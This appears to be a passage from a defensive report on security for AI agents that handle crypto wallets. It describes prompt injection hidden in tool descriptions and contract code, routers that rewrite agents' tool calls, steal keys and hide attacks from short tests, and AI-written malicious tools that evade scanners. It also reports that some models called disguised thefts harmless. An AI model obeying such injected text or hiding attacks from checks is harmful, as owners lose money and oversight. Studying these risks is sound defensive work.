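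Protos' *More oracle exploits as Ostium loses over $20M* reports that investigators suspected someone had stolen the private key used to sign Ostium's prices. The security company Decurity pointed to a transaction in which the attacker used false prices they had signed to drain about 11.86 million USDC. If the key was stolen, the false prices carried valid signatures, and Ostium's contract worked as designed when it accepted them. The attacker soon exchanged the USDC, which Circle could have frozen, for ETH and sent the ETH to a mixer.

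Four days earlier, the lending service Bonzo Lend lost $9 million when its oracle accepted a wildly inflated price. Protos reports that Supra, the oracle's maker, had fixed the faulty verification code on 11 other blockchains in the days before the attack, but not on Hedera, which Bonzo Lend used. Neither report mentions an AI agent among the victims. An agent with deposits in Ostium's vault would still have lost money, however well it resisted prompt injection.

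### Why an authentic answer can be false

A price service can sign its answers. The signed text should include the time and the question, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine answer and resend it after the price has changed.

If a website doesn't sign its data, an oracle can fetch the data with a small program running inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor designed to prevent even the computer's operator from reading or changing what is inside. When the program starts, the hardware computes the program's hash and signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains it. The agent's software compares this hash with the hash of a reviewed program. If they match, and the program checks each website's security certificate, the agent's owner has good evidence of which server sent the data and that the oracle's operator did not alter it.

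As with props, this evidence doesn't show that the data is true. In the pool example, the pool really held 500 ETH and 5 million USDC, so an attested reading of 10,000 would have been authentic. Algithami describes "sentiment oracles" that collect news and social media posts for agents. Such an oracle could prove where each post came from even if they all repeated the same false claim.

An accurate price can also be used for the wrong asset. In February 2026 the lending service Ploutos Money used a bitcoin price oracle to value USDC. The bitcoin price itself may have been correct. Protos' *DeFi exploiter targets lending protocols with oracle tricks* reports that an attacker put up eight USDC as collateral and borrowed 187 ETH, and that the service lost almost $400,000. At another lender, Moonwell, a faulty change that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped write valued the token cbETH at $1.12 instead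 of about $2,200, which left $1.8 million in bad debt. Simple plausibility checks could have stopped both errors. Ploutos, for example, could have rejected any USDC price outside the range from $0.90 to $1.10.

### Tools with malicious code

Agents also get facts from tools, and most owners install tools that somebody else wrote. The model reads a tool's description when it decides which tool to call, so an instruction hidden there works like any other prompt injection. A tool's code can also do harm without influencing the model, because it usually runs with the agent's permissions and may be able to read the files that hold the agent's memory and passwords.

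*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scanners can detect malicious code in tools. The researchers had language models write tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including stealing passwords, planting entries in the agent's memory and downloading further programs. They then ran each tool and kept it only if it did the intended harm and differed enough from earlier ones. Models with their safety training intact still wrote tools of all 13 kinds, and the commercial models cost one to three cents per tool.

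This produced 1,300 tools that had only malicious functions. The researchers also inserted malicious code into 5,727 real tools from public directories, and kept the real tools from another 1,147 code repositories as a harmless comparison group. The table averages the scanners' results over all 13 behaviours. VirusTotal scanned only a sample of the altered tools.

| Scanner | Missed, purely malicious tools | Missed, altered real tools | False alarms on harmless repositories |
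|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Using all six scanners together gave the highest accuracy, 81 percent. A program that called everything malicious would have scored 86 percent, because the test contained far more malicious tools than harmless repositories. AI-Infra-Guard caught only 38 percent of the malicious tools in this test, compared with 87 percent of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues tested. Cisco's scanner missed every tool that planted false memories.

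Hu and colleagues wrote the malicious code for the test, and malicious tools seem to be rare in public directories. Their 13 behaviours also omit one of the simplest attacks on an agent with a wallet, in which a tool returns a false balance or price. The tool can do this without opening a private file or contacting a suspicious server, so a scanner that looks for those actions would have little to detect. The agent's software can catch the false value by reading the balance directly from the blockchain or comparing the price with other sources.

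### Tools that change after approval

A review of a program does not cover later versions. In March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular program for connecting agents to language models. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the incident to dependency confusion, which tricks software into fetching an attacker's package instead of the intended one. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) attributes it to a stolen credential for publishing LiteLLM. If that is right, a developer who had approved an earlier version and allowed automatic updates could have received malware from the usual source.

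As with skill files, an owner can block unreviewed updates by recording the hash of a tool's code and description. This is less effective for tools that run on their maker's server. The agent's software can detect a change in the description, but the owner can't see when the maker changes the code. For these tools, the owner has to limit what information they receive and check what they return.

### Routers that alter a model's reply

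Many agents reach their language model through a model router, an intermediary that forwards requests to providers such as OpenAI or Anthropic and returns the replies. Routers let people switch between models, pay less or use models that are unavailable in their country. Encryption protects the connections on either side of the router, but the router decrypts everything it forwards, so it can change the context before the model receives it or change a tool call after the model writes it. In the ETH swap, a router could replace the exchange's address with a thief's, and the agent's software would receive a normal-looking call. A better model would not prevent this, because the router makes the change after the model has finished.

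In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers, 28 paid and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one took ETH from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed. That wallet held less than $50, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which draws on the full paper. Stealing a key from passing traffic takes almost no effort, so a small balance offers little protection. Keeping the key away from the model, as ElizaOS does, prevents this particular theft.

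Two of the routers hid their attacks from short tests. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only when the agent was running commands without human approval and working on code written in Rust or Go. The tests may have failed to trigger other hidden attacks. But most of the routers came from Chinese-language markets and communities, so the 2 percent rate of altered tool calls may not apply to large commercial services.

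*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later tested 20 paid routers, from better-known kinds of service, that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. It screened 3,332 replies to ordinary programming and setup requests and confirmed no malicious insertions. This is consistent with the earlier result of Liu and colleagues, who found one malicious router among 28 paid ones. At that rate, a random sample of 20 would contain none about half the time. The tests also used single requests, without working tools or credentials, which might not trigger a selective attack.

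Wu and colleagues did find other problems. Four routers returned tool calls although the request had disabled tools, so an agent's software should enforce that setting itself. Answers from seven of the ten routers that charged less than the official service differed measurably from the official service's answers, as did those from two of the ten that charged the same or more. Some routers may have used a cheaper model, but the test couldn't identify which model had answered. An owner who tested an agent with one model may therefore be running it with another. Five routers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The extra tokens may be a billing error, a markup or text that the router added to the agent's context.

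### Checking a reply that came through a router

Coding agents do little to detect altered model replies. Fu and colleagues inserted malicious actions into the model replies sent to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The crudest attack replaced the model's reply, while subtler ones rewrote its explanation to match the added action. Without extra safeguards, the agents blocked 0 percent of attacks in every version. An allowlist and a review by another language model both helped, but neither stopped every attack.

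In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues tested defences that need no help from the model's provider, using attack samples they had generated. A strict filter on downloads and software packages blocked all the standard attacks and only 1 percent of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time, for instance by putting the malicious file on an approved site. A detector for unusual tool calls caught 89 percent of plain attacks but only about half of the disguised ones.

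Payments are easier to check than general computer commands. Comparing the payment details with the user's request exposes a substituted recipient, whether it came from a false memory or a router. For details the user left out, such as the exchange's address, the agent's software needs a record that did not pass through the router.

A provider could solve part of the problem by signing each tool call, so the agent's software could confirm that it came from the model. Liu and colleagues proposed such signatures but knew of no major provider that offered them. The signature would also have to cover the request. Otherwise, a router could change the request and pass on a correctly signed reply to the changed version. Signing would not stop a router from copying passwords.

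Connecting directly to the provider avoids the router but gives up its lower prices and easy switching. Running one's own router removes the unknown operator, but the software can still be faulty. In August 2026, LiteLLM's developers disclosed a flaw that let any logged-in user make the program send its provider credentials to a server of the user's choice.

### Routers in attested hardware

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) proposes AEGIS, a router design that does not require trusting the router's operator. AEGIS puts the part that handles readable messages inside an enclave and leaves accounts and billing on an ordinary computer. Software on the owner's side sends a request only if the enclave's attestation matches the hash of a program that the owner, or someone the owner trusts, has reviewed. The enclave then passes the request to a provider on a fixed list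 and returns the reply, without changing either. The operator handles only encrypted text and cannot read passwords or rewrite tool calls.

Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of router attack, including delayed attacks and password theft. All four worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The AEGIS prototype added about 6 milliseconds to a small request and 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte one, which is short compared with the roughly one second a model takes to answer. The designers ran these tests themselves, and AEGIS's security against other attackers depends on assumptions that the tests did not cover.

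The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, the number of tokens, the choice of provider and the credential the owner uses to log in to the router. Earlier research has reconstructed text from the sizes and timing of encrypted replies, and an operator might use such clues to guess when an agent is about to trade. The operator can also delay or refuse requests, which could be costly while a price is moving.

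AEGIS also depends on the security of the enclave hardware, and researchers have extracted secrets from other enclaves by observing side effects such as patterns of memory access. Attestation identifies the program but cannot show that it is harmless, so someone still has to read the 851 lines of code that handle the messages. Xie and colleagues tested whether coding agents could help with this review by planting ten flaws in the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, but a small test with known flaws is weak evidence about subtle ones. The design also assumes that the provider and model are honest, and it delivers the agent's context without checking whether the prices in it are correct.

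## Fraudulent contracts, tokens and addresses

An agent can receive correct prices over a secure connection and still send its money to a fraudster. On most blockchains, anyone can publish a contract, create a token with any name or generate a new address, and nobody checks what it is for.

A fraudulent contract does what its maker intended, so it may contain no programming error, and a tool that is good at finding errors may miss the fraud. The change at Moonwell that mispriced cbETH, by contrast, was a mistake that its makers would have corrected if they had noticed it.

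### How the frauds work

In one of the simplest frauds, a website offers something attractive, such as a free token, and asks the agent to approve a USDC allowance for its contract. The approval doesn't change the wallet's balance, but if the allowance is unlimited, the contract can later take all the USDC in the wallet, including any that arrives after the approval. Honest exchanges often request unlimited allowances too, so the agent can't identify a fraud from the request alone.

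Other swindlers build the fraud into a token, whose contract code determines whether a transfer goes through. *TrapHunter* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Squid Game token, which caused losses of more than $3.3 million. Its contract stopped ordinary holders from selling to the exchange's pool but let the developer's address sell. Because almost nobody can sell such a token, each purchase pushes the price up, which attracts more buyers.

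The owner can also wait until people have bought. Some legitimate tokens charge a small fee on each transfer. A swindler might set the fee at 1 percent while people are buying and later raise it to 99 percent, so that a holder who sells $1,000 worth receives $10. In another scam token that Wu and colleagues examined, a function that appeared to calculate fees also checked whether the recipient was on a hidden list. By adding the exchange's pool to the list, the owner could make every later sale fail. A simulated purchase and sale would have shown nothing wrong before the pool was added.

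Some token contracts let the owner create new tokens without limit. Suppose a pool holds 1 million tokens and $100,000. If the owner creates another 99 million and sells them to the pool, the rule x · y = k leaves $1,000 in it, and the owner takes $99,000. Wu and colleagues also found contracts that destroy holders' tokens, change balances directly or record transfers that never happened. A false transfer record could fool an agent that counts incoming payments by reading these records.

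A fake pool can pair genuine ETH with counterfeit USDC. A swap there succeeds and the wallet shows a balance labelled "USDC", but Circle won't redeem it. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 55,064 tokens that imitate the 100 largest genuine ones, including 6,106 imitations of USDC. The count includes every token that shares a genuine token's symbol, so a few may be honest. Swindlers use many of the others to fake payment records and never offer them for sale. A fake bridge takes a deposit on one blockchain and never releases the matching tokens on the other. The deposit is a valid transaction, so an agent that checks only whether it went through will miss the fraud.

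The code a contract runs can also change after a review. Many contracts are proxies, which hold the assets and forward each call to a second contract that contains the working code. The proxy's owner can point it to a different second contract at any time. Developers use proxies to fix bugs, and USDC is one example, but a dishonest owner can publish harmless code, wait for deposits and then replace it with malicious code. Any allowance the agent has granted to the proxy remains valid under the new code because it names the proxy's address.

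### Addresses that resemble a known one

An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits, and wallets often display only the first and last few. In address poisoning, an attacker watches for a payment and generates an address whose visible digits match the recipient's. The attacker then gets the lookalike into the sender's transaction history, for example by sending a tiny sum from it, and waits for the sender to copy the wrong address. Popular token contracts also let anyone record a transfer of zero tokens from somebody else's wallet, so an attacker can make it look as if the owner has already paid the lookalike.

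In *Blockchain Address Poisoning* (2025), Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues searched two years of transfers for address poisoning attacks, starting from payments in major stablecoins. Dau and colleagues later reported higher totals, partly because they covered a longer period on Ethereum and included ETH and 100 tokens.

| Source | Blockchain and period | Poisoning transfers | Payments to attackers | Loss |
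|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya and colleagues | Ethereum, July 2022 to June 2024 | 17.4 million | 1,738 | $79.3 million |
| Tsuchiya and colleagues | BNB Smart Chain, same period | 252.7 million | 4,895 | $4.5 million |
| Dau and colleagues | Ethereum, November 2022 to May 2025 | 56.4 million | 4,209 | $166.3 million |

Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded on Ethereum in the earlier study, but the average return was still about $4.60 per attempt ($79.3 million over 17.4 million attempts), more than the roughly one dollar that Tsuchiya and colleagues estimated a poisoning transfer cost. On BNB Smart Chain, the average return was just under two cents and the cost was about one cent. These costs exclude generating the lookalike addresses.

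Two thefts account for more than half of the loss that Dau and colleagues found. In one, the victim transferred $20 million in the stablecoin USDT, which its issuer froze. In the other, in May 2024, the victim first sent 0.05 ETH to the correct address, possibly as a test. The attacker responded with a fake transfer of the same size from an address with the same first four and last six digits as the correct one. About an hour later, the victim sent 1,155 WBTC (a token that represents bitcoin), worth about $70 million, to the lookalike address. A test payment is useful only if the full payment goes to exactly the same address.

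Poisoning increased after 3 December 2025, when an upgrade called Fusaka lowered Ethereum's fees. *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum*, by Etherscan, a website for looking up Ethereum's records, reports that USDT transfers of less than one cent rose from 4.2 million in the 90 days before the upgrade to 29.9 million in the 90 days after, though not all of these were attacks. Protos' *Ethereum address poisoning spike, ‘wallets aren’t ready’ says researcher* reports that a researcher named Sergeenkov found an increase from 30,000 to 167,000 poisoning transfers a day. Over 73 days, thefts rose from $4.9 million to $63.3 million, while the number of successful attacks rose only 2.6-fold. The average theft was about five times larger, which suggests that a few very large losses made up much of the total.

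Blockaid's *Address Poisoning* claims a much higher success rate, about one in 200. The academic figure is safer to use because Blockaid sells protection against these attacks and may define an attempt or a success differently.

These counts don't separate agents from people. In principle an agent's software is harder to fool, because it can compare all 40 digits. An attacker with fast hardware can match ten chosen digits in about 16¹⁰, or 1.1 trillion, attempts, but can't feasibly match all 40. However, the software needs the correct address for comparison. If a user says "pay the designer again" and the model looks up the last payment in the transaction history, it may find the lookalike and copy every digit accurately. The attacker has then planted a false memory on the blockchain, without access to the agent's database. Quantstamp's *When AI Meets Blockchain* warns more generally that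 planted data can exploit people's trust in the ledger. As with any other false memory, checking the recipient against confirmed contacts would expose the lookalike.

### Confirming the address and matching the code

Before an agent pays or approves a new contract, it can run a series of checks, starting with the easiest. It first confirms the address with an independent source, as a developer does with an address in a tutorial. Programming sites are a poor source for this. *Lost in Blockchain Address Misuse* collected addresses from GitHub and Stack Exchange and linked 65,340 high-risk cases to losses of more than $574.8 million from several kinds of misuse, not only fraud. The agent can then save the confirmed address and the name of its blockchain to its own list to avoid repeating the search. Confirming the address catches lookalikes and counterfeit tokens, but it doesn't show whether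 the intended recipient is honest, since a scam project's own website gives the scam's real address.

Next, the agent can check whether the contract's source code is public. A blockchain stores only bytecode, the compiled instructions that its computers run. Developers can publish the source code on a site such as Etherscan, which compiles it with the stated compiler version and settings and compares the result with the bytecode at the address. If the two match, the published code is the program that will run. For a proxy, the agent also has to check the second contract, and check again whenever the owner replaces it.

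Missing source code is a useful warning sign. Tsuchiya and colleagues found source code matching the deployed contract for only 7 of 6,280 contracts they had classed as counterfeit tokens and 8 of 3,480 attack contracts. A few of those 15 turned out to be legitimate, but in others the attackers had published their own code. Matched source is weaker evidence that a contract is safe. Public code can contain a Squid-style trap, and a comment promising that fees will never exceed 2 percent may be false, because matching doesn't verify comments.

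### Looking for owner powers

With the source code, the agent's software can list the actions that only the owner can take, such as raising fees, creating tokens, blocking addresses or replacing the code. It should check the limits on these powers as well as the current settings, because an owner who charges a 1 percent fee today may be able to set any fee tomorrow. Code that rejects any fee above 5 percent protects buyers from higher fees, provided that nobody can replace the code.

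The software can then look up who holds these powers. They are riskier in the hands of one private key than in a contract that requires several signatures and delays every change by two days, which gives users time to leave. But an owner who has these powers won't necessarily abuse them. Circle can freeze USDC and change its code, and an agent that refused every token with such powers could hardly use stablecoins. The search can also miss a power that the contract's author has disguised, like the hidden list in the fee function.

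### Analysing the code for flaws and for fraud

Conventional scanners look for known types of mistake. Slither examines code without running it, and Mythril works out which inputs could lead to a dangerous result. *The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026) cites a test by Durieux and colleagues in which nine such tools examined 47,587 contracts and none detected every category of flaw. A contract that blocks sales to a pool may pass them all, because its code contains no mistake. Scanners can also report a flaw where there is none. Schefold cites a study by Torres and colleagues that found 690 contracts on Ethereum that only appear vulnerable. Their makers aim to keep the money that would-be thieves send when they try to exploit the supposed mistake.

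Wu and colleagues' tool, TrapHunter, looks for deliberate traps. It compares a token's code with a standard version from OpenZeppelin and uses a language model to judge whether each difference looks harmful. It then replays the suspicious steps on a copy of the blockchain to see whether they work. On 269 real contracts, averaged over three models, it found 85.4 percent of the traps, and 81.8 percent of the traps it reported were real.

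Those are good results, but the second figure would probably be lower in everyday use. Wu and colleagues describe the 269 contracts as malicious, and a detector can raise few false alarms when almost everything it checks is fraudulent. TrapHunter also needs source code, which most counterfeit tokens in the poisoning study lacked.

Tests of AI agents in this field have mostly concerned mistakes in contracts. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 541 real attacks to test whether agents can find a flaw, exploit it on a copy of the blockchain and repair it. An agent could score well and still fail to recognize a contract designed to let its owner take the deposits, because such a contract works as intended.

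### Warning lists

Checking an address against a warning list takes less than a second, but, like lists of scam websites, these lists miss frauds that nobody has reported. New addresses also cost almost nothing to create. Tsuchiya and colleagues found that attackers on Ethereum had used 6.5 million lookalike addresses.

Lists of approved tokens avoid this problem but cover few tokens. According to Wu and colleagues, Etherscan listed 1,646,089 token contracts in July 2025, and only 2,147 had a reputation of "OK" or "Neutral". They interpret this as evidence that suspicious or unverified tokens dominate. Most of the others may never have been rated, so an agent that treats unrated tokens as fraudulent would reject many legitimate ones. That may be acceptable for an agent that only needs to swap ETH for USDC.

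### What language models see in a disguised contract

A model can read a contract and explain it in ordinary language, which no scanner does well. Schefold tested whether models can also recognise deliberately hidden fraud. He gave 22 models the bytecode of 13 contracts written for the test. Nine contained a disguised way for a privileged party to take the deposits, two contained an undisguised one, and two were harmless. Across 8,528 answers, the models caught 41.0 percent of the undisguised frauds and 21.0 percent of the disguised ones. They caught only 2 to 4 percent of the frauds with the hardest disguises, which spread the theft over several functions or hid which function the contract would call. Only five models, from two companies, caught more than half of the disguised frauds.

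Some models described the theft correctly but called it harmless, because they accepted the contract's presentation of it as routine accounting. Such an answer is worse than no answer, since it gives the agent a detailed reason to go ahead. Some of the test contracts also contained text addressed to the model, so a contract's code is another place to hide a prompt injection. Telling the models to ignore such text did not help overall.

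Schefold gave the models one attempt and no source code, tools or transaction history, which are harsher conditions than an agent has to face. He also refined the contracts by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made them unusually hard for related models. Source code would probably help, even though it can contain misleading comments. Schefold cites 9,366 trials by Thornton in which such comments changed the detection rate by at most about 5 percent. But Thornton tested models on finding flaws, so the result may not hold for hidden fraud.

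False alarms have been a serious problem in flaw detection as well. In an early test by David and colleagues, also cited by Schefold, GPT-4 and Claude identified the flaw in about 40 percent of 52 contracts that attackers had already exploited. Fewer than 5 percent of the flaws the models reported were real. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may do much better, but an owner cannot infer from any model's success at finding flaws how many frauds an agent will catch.

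### When most warnings are wrong

Suppose an agent screens 10,000 contracts, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 95 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest contracts. This hypothetical detector is better than most of the detectors described above.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
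| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The share of warnings that are right is

190 / (190 + 490) ≈ 28%

because honest contracts are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more warnings than the frauds do.

An agent that stops at every warning refuses 680 contracts, 490 of them legitimate, but the risk of fraud in the contracts it does use falls from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. Stopping is usually the right choice even though most warnings are wrong. If the agent instead put the same sum into each of the 680 contracts, it would lose the whole sum 190 times, and the other 490 trades would each have to earn 39 percent to cover the losses. Ordinary swaps earn far less, and the agent can often make the same trade through a contract it has already checked.

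As with price checks, the balance changes when a delay is expensive. A warning should not stop the agent from cancelling an allowance, because the agent needs to cancel it if the warning is right. Asking the owner each time has the usual weakness of frequent approval requests, and the problem is worse here because about seven in ten requests would concern an honest contract.

According to *SoK*, a survey of blockchain agents, ElizaOS can already score a proposed operation and automatically block it if the score falls below a threshold that the developer chooses. A stricter threshold catches more frauds but also blocks more honest contracts, so the best setting depends on how common fraud is where the agent trades. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of fraudulent contracts and 95 percent of honest ones. If half of all contracts were fraudulent, as might be the case among newly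 launched tokens, 95 percent of its warnings would be right. But 5 percent of the contracts it passed would still be frauds, which is too many for an agent that buys dozens of them.

The example also assumes that scammers do not adapt their contracts to evade the detector. If they did, it might catch far fewer frauds. At the 21 percent catch rate for Schefold's disguised contracts, and with the same 5 percent false alarm rate, the detector would catch 42 frauds and miss 158. Only 8 percent of its warnings would be correct, and 1.7 percent of the contracts it passed would be fraudulent, only slightly below the 2 percent without screening.

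## Limits on what the agent's wallet may do

Screening contracts, messages and memories misses some attacks, so an owner also needs to limit what one bad decision can cost. The usual approach is to assume that the agent will sometimes be deceived and to restrict what it can sign. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by agents, makes the same assumption. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

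Like a reference monitor, these limits have to sit outside the model, where the agent cannot remove them. For companies that deploy agents, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points to established controls in the surrounding infrastructure. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that such limits make an agent useful, because its economic value comes from the range of actions an owner can safely delegate, and few owners would delegate much to an agent that can do anything.

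### Who can sign

In the simplest arrangement, the agent's software holds the wallet's private key, and the network accepts anything the software signs. Only that software enforces any spending rules, so an intruder who copies the key can ignore them. The only firm limit on the loss is the wallet's balance. An owner who keeps $200 in the wallet can lose $200, plus whatever arrives before the owner notices the theft. Nobody can cancel a stolen key, so the owner has to move the remaining money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

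Alternatively, the key can be held by a custodian, a company that looks after cryptocurrency for its customers. The agent logs in and requests a payment, and the custodian's server checks the owner's rules before signing. If someone steals the agent's login, the custodian can cancel it without having to move the money. Algithami notes that the risk of key theft has encouraged schemes that split the power to sign among several computers. These schemes don't protect against a deceived agent if every computer signs whatever the agent requests.

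Only the final signature reaches the blockchain, so a custodian's rules exist only on its servers. A breach or a careless update can remove them without any visible change to the wallet, much as Bankr's developers dropped their block on Grok in a rewrite. The owner also depends on the custodian to stay online and to process legitimate payments.

A smart-contract wallet can put the rules on the blockchain itself. A contract holds the money, and its code carries out only the requests that the rules allow. The owner keeps a main key with full control and gives the agent a temporary key with narrow powers, such as paying three named suppliers up to 50 USDC a day until Friday. Anyone who steals the temporary key gets only those powers.

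*SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes ERC-4337, a common standard for such wallets. The agent signs a request called a UserOperation, and a service called a bundler submits it to a shared contract, the entry point. The entry point calls the wallet's validation code, which checks the signature and the owner's rules. The payment goes ahead only if both checks pass. A third party can cover the fee, so the agent doesn't need ETH.

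Safe, another widely used smart-contract wallet, normally requires signatures from a set number of owners, such as two out of three. The owners can also enable a module, a separate contract that can move the wallet's money without those signatures. For example, a module can let the agent's key spend up to 100 USDC a day while larger payments still need two owners. But the module's own code enforces this limit, and a faulty or malicious module can empty the wallet, so the owners should review a module as carefully as they would a new co-owner.

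Rules on the blockchain have weaknesses too. A bug in the wallet's code can expose everything it holds, and whoever steals the main key can change the rules. Since May 2025, ordinary Ethereum accounts have been able to adopt a contract's rules, but the account's original private key still overrides them, so the agent must never have that key.

Some products combine the two approaches, using a contract on the blockchain and a company's server that checks the spending caps and adds a second signature. An owner can find out where a rule is enforced by asking whether a payment that breaks it would still go through if an intruder controlled the server.

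### What each rule can stop

Most spending rules can run in either place, but they don't work in quite the same way.

| Rule | In a smart-contract wallet | On a custodian's server | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | Counts tokens; needs an oracle to count dollars | Can convert to dollars with the company's own prices | A thief makes many small payments |
| Cap per period | The contract keeps a running total | The server keeps a running total | Money leaves by a route the total doesn't include |
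| Allowlist | Compares the full address | Compares the full address | An approved contract passes the money on |
| Permitted functions | Rejects calls to any other function | Refuses to sign any other call | A permitted function receives harmful arguments |
| Time window | Uses the time recorded in the block | Uses the server's clock | The theft happens inside the window |
| Revocation | Takes effect once a block includes the owner's transaction | Takes effect as soon as the company acts | Earlier payments and allowances stand |
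| Second approver | Requires another signature | Waits for another person's approval | The approver doesn't look closely |

Circle's Agent Wallets can cap the USDC an agent moves per payment, day, week and month, as Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues describe in *I-HITL* (2026).

A cap on each payment addresses errors like Lobstar Wilde's, but a dollar cap would have needed a reliable price for the new token the agent gave away, and there was none. A rule against sending more than 1 percent of any holding in one payment would have stopped the transfer without needing a price.

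Allowlists and function rules need similar care. Suppose the wallet lets the agent call only the swap function of one well-known exchange. On many exchanges, that function takes the recipient of the purchased tokens as an argument. A deceived agent could then make a permitted swap that sends the tokens to a thief. To prevent this, the rule must also require that the recipient be the agent's wallet.

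An allowance can be dangerous when given to a stranger, but it can also serve as a simple spending limit for the agent. For example, the owner can keep the money in a separate wallet and approve an allowance of 100 USDC for the agent's address. The USDC contract then rejects any attempt to take more. The allowance doesn't restrict where the money goes, and it doesn't reset daily, so the owner has to renew it each time the agent uses it up.

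### A theft under a $100 daily cap

Suppose a wallet holds $8,000 in USDC, the agent may spend $100 a day, and a thief gains control of the agent. The owner notices after three days and revokes the agent's key. The most the thief can have taken is

daily cap × days on which the thief could spend = $100 × 3 = $300

or less if the agent's ordinary payments used part of the cap. The exact figure depends on when the cap resets. If it resets at midnight and the theft begins just before then, 72 hours can touch four calendar days, and the loss can reach $400. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period avoids this.

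Detection time matters as much as the cap, since an owner who checks the wallet once a month could lose about $3,000. A temporary key that expires after one day limits the loss to $200, even if the cap resets at midnight. The expiry helps only if the software doesn't renew the key automatically.

These figures assume that no money can leave the wallet outside the cap. The most obvious gap is an allowance, which lets another contract withdraw tokens from the wallet, because a cap that counts only transfers doesn't include it. If a thief's contract has an unlimited allowance, it can take all $8,000 at once, because the USDC contract moves the tokens without running the wallet's rules again. The wallet should either count the full allowance as spending or reject allowances except for exact amounts to approved contracts.

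Payments through x402 can create another gap, because the facilitator, not the wallet, submits the signed transfer. The USDC contract checks only that the wallet accepts the signature. This check usually follows the ERC-1271 standard, which makes the call read-only, so the wallet can't add the payment to its running total. An owner can keep a small balance for x402 in a separate wallet and let the main wallet refill it within the daily cap. Transaction fees should also count towards a cap, because otherwise a thief can waste the wallet's ETH on them.

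### The operator's control panel and the AIXBT theft

Anyone who can change a wallet's rules can also remove them, so an agent's control panel needs as much protection as its wallet. On 18 March 2025, an intruder in the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, stole about 55 ETH, worth around $100,000.

Marino and Juels attribute the loss to command injection, but the agent's maintainer, who writes as rxbt, denied that anyone had tricked it. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the maintainer said a hacker had entered a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led to the loss. The agent's X account first posted that it "got baited" into sending the ETH, then changed its tone after the maintainer's explanation. It also gave the loss as 30 ETH. Those posts are weak evidence, as is Bankrbot's own explanation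 of the 14-wallet breach.

The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports the maintainer's denial but suggests that the attacker coaxed the agent through social media posts. It also notes that there was no detailed technical breakdown at the time. The maintainer was better placed than outside observers to know what happened, but had a reason to blame a stolen login rather than an agent that could be tricked. The evidence better supports entry through the panel. It is unclear whether the model then treated the queued replies as genuine requests or the software carried them out without a decision by the model.

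If the maintainer is right, the panel was an input to the agent, and the intruder's commands there had the operator's authority. A filter on public posts would not have checked them. A spending cap would have limited the loss, but only if the intruder couldn't raise it from the same panel. To prevent that, an owner can require the main key for any change to the rules and delay increases in the cap by a day, while letting reductions take effect at once. A smaller balance would also have limited the loss. AIXBT's operators called the affected wallet a "simulation wallet", used for model portfolios, but it held real ETH.

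### What a signed AP2 mandate proves

A spending cap applies to all of an agent's purchases, whereas AP2 lets the user authorise a single purchase through signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Google published AP2 in September 2025, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026. AP2 works with several payment methods, and its developers supply an example that pays through x402.

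AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. If the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs a description of it. The Payment Mandate and the Checkout Mandate both contain a hash of that signed description, so changing the price by one cent makes them invalid. The user reviews the purchase on a "trusted surface", such as a payment app, which must not use a language model. After the user approves, the company that manages the payment method checks the Payment Mandate, and the merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the cart it signed.

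If the user is away, the agent needs conditions that the user has signed in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. These signed conditions, called open mandates, name the agent's public key, and AP2 recommends making them expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the agent itself signs closed mandates for that purchase. The merchant can then verify that the user authorised this agent, that the cart is unchanged and that it meets the conditions, so a thief who takes over the agent can't use the shoe mandate to buy a $900 phone.

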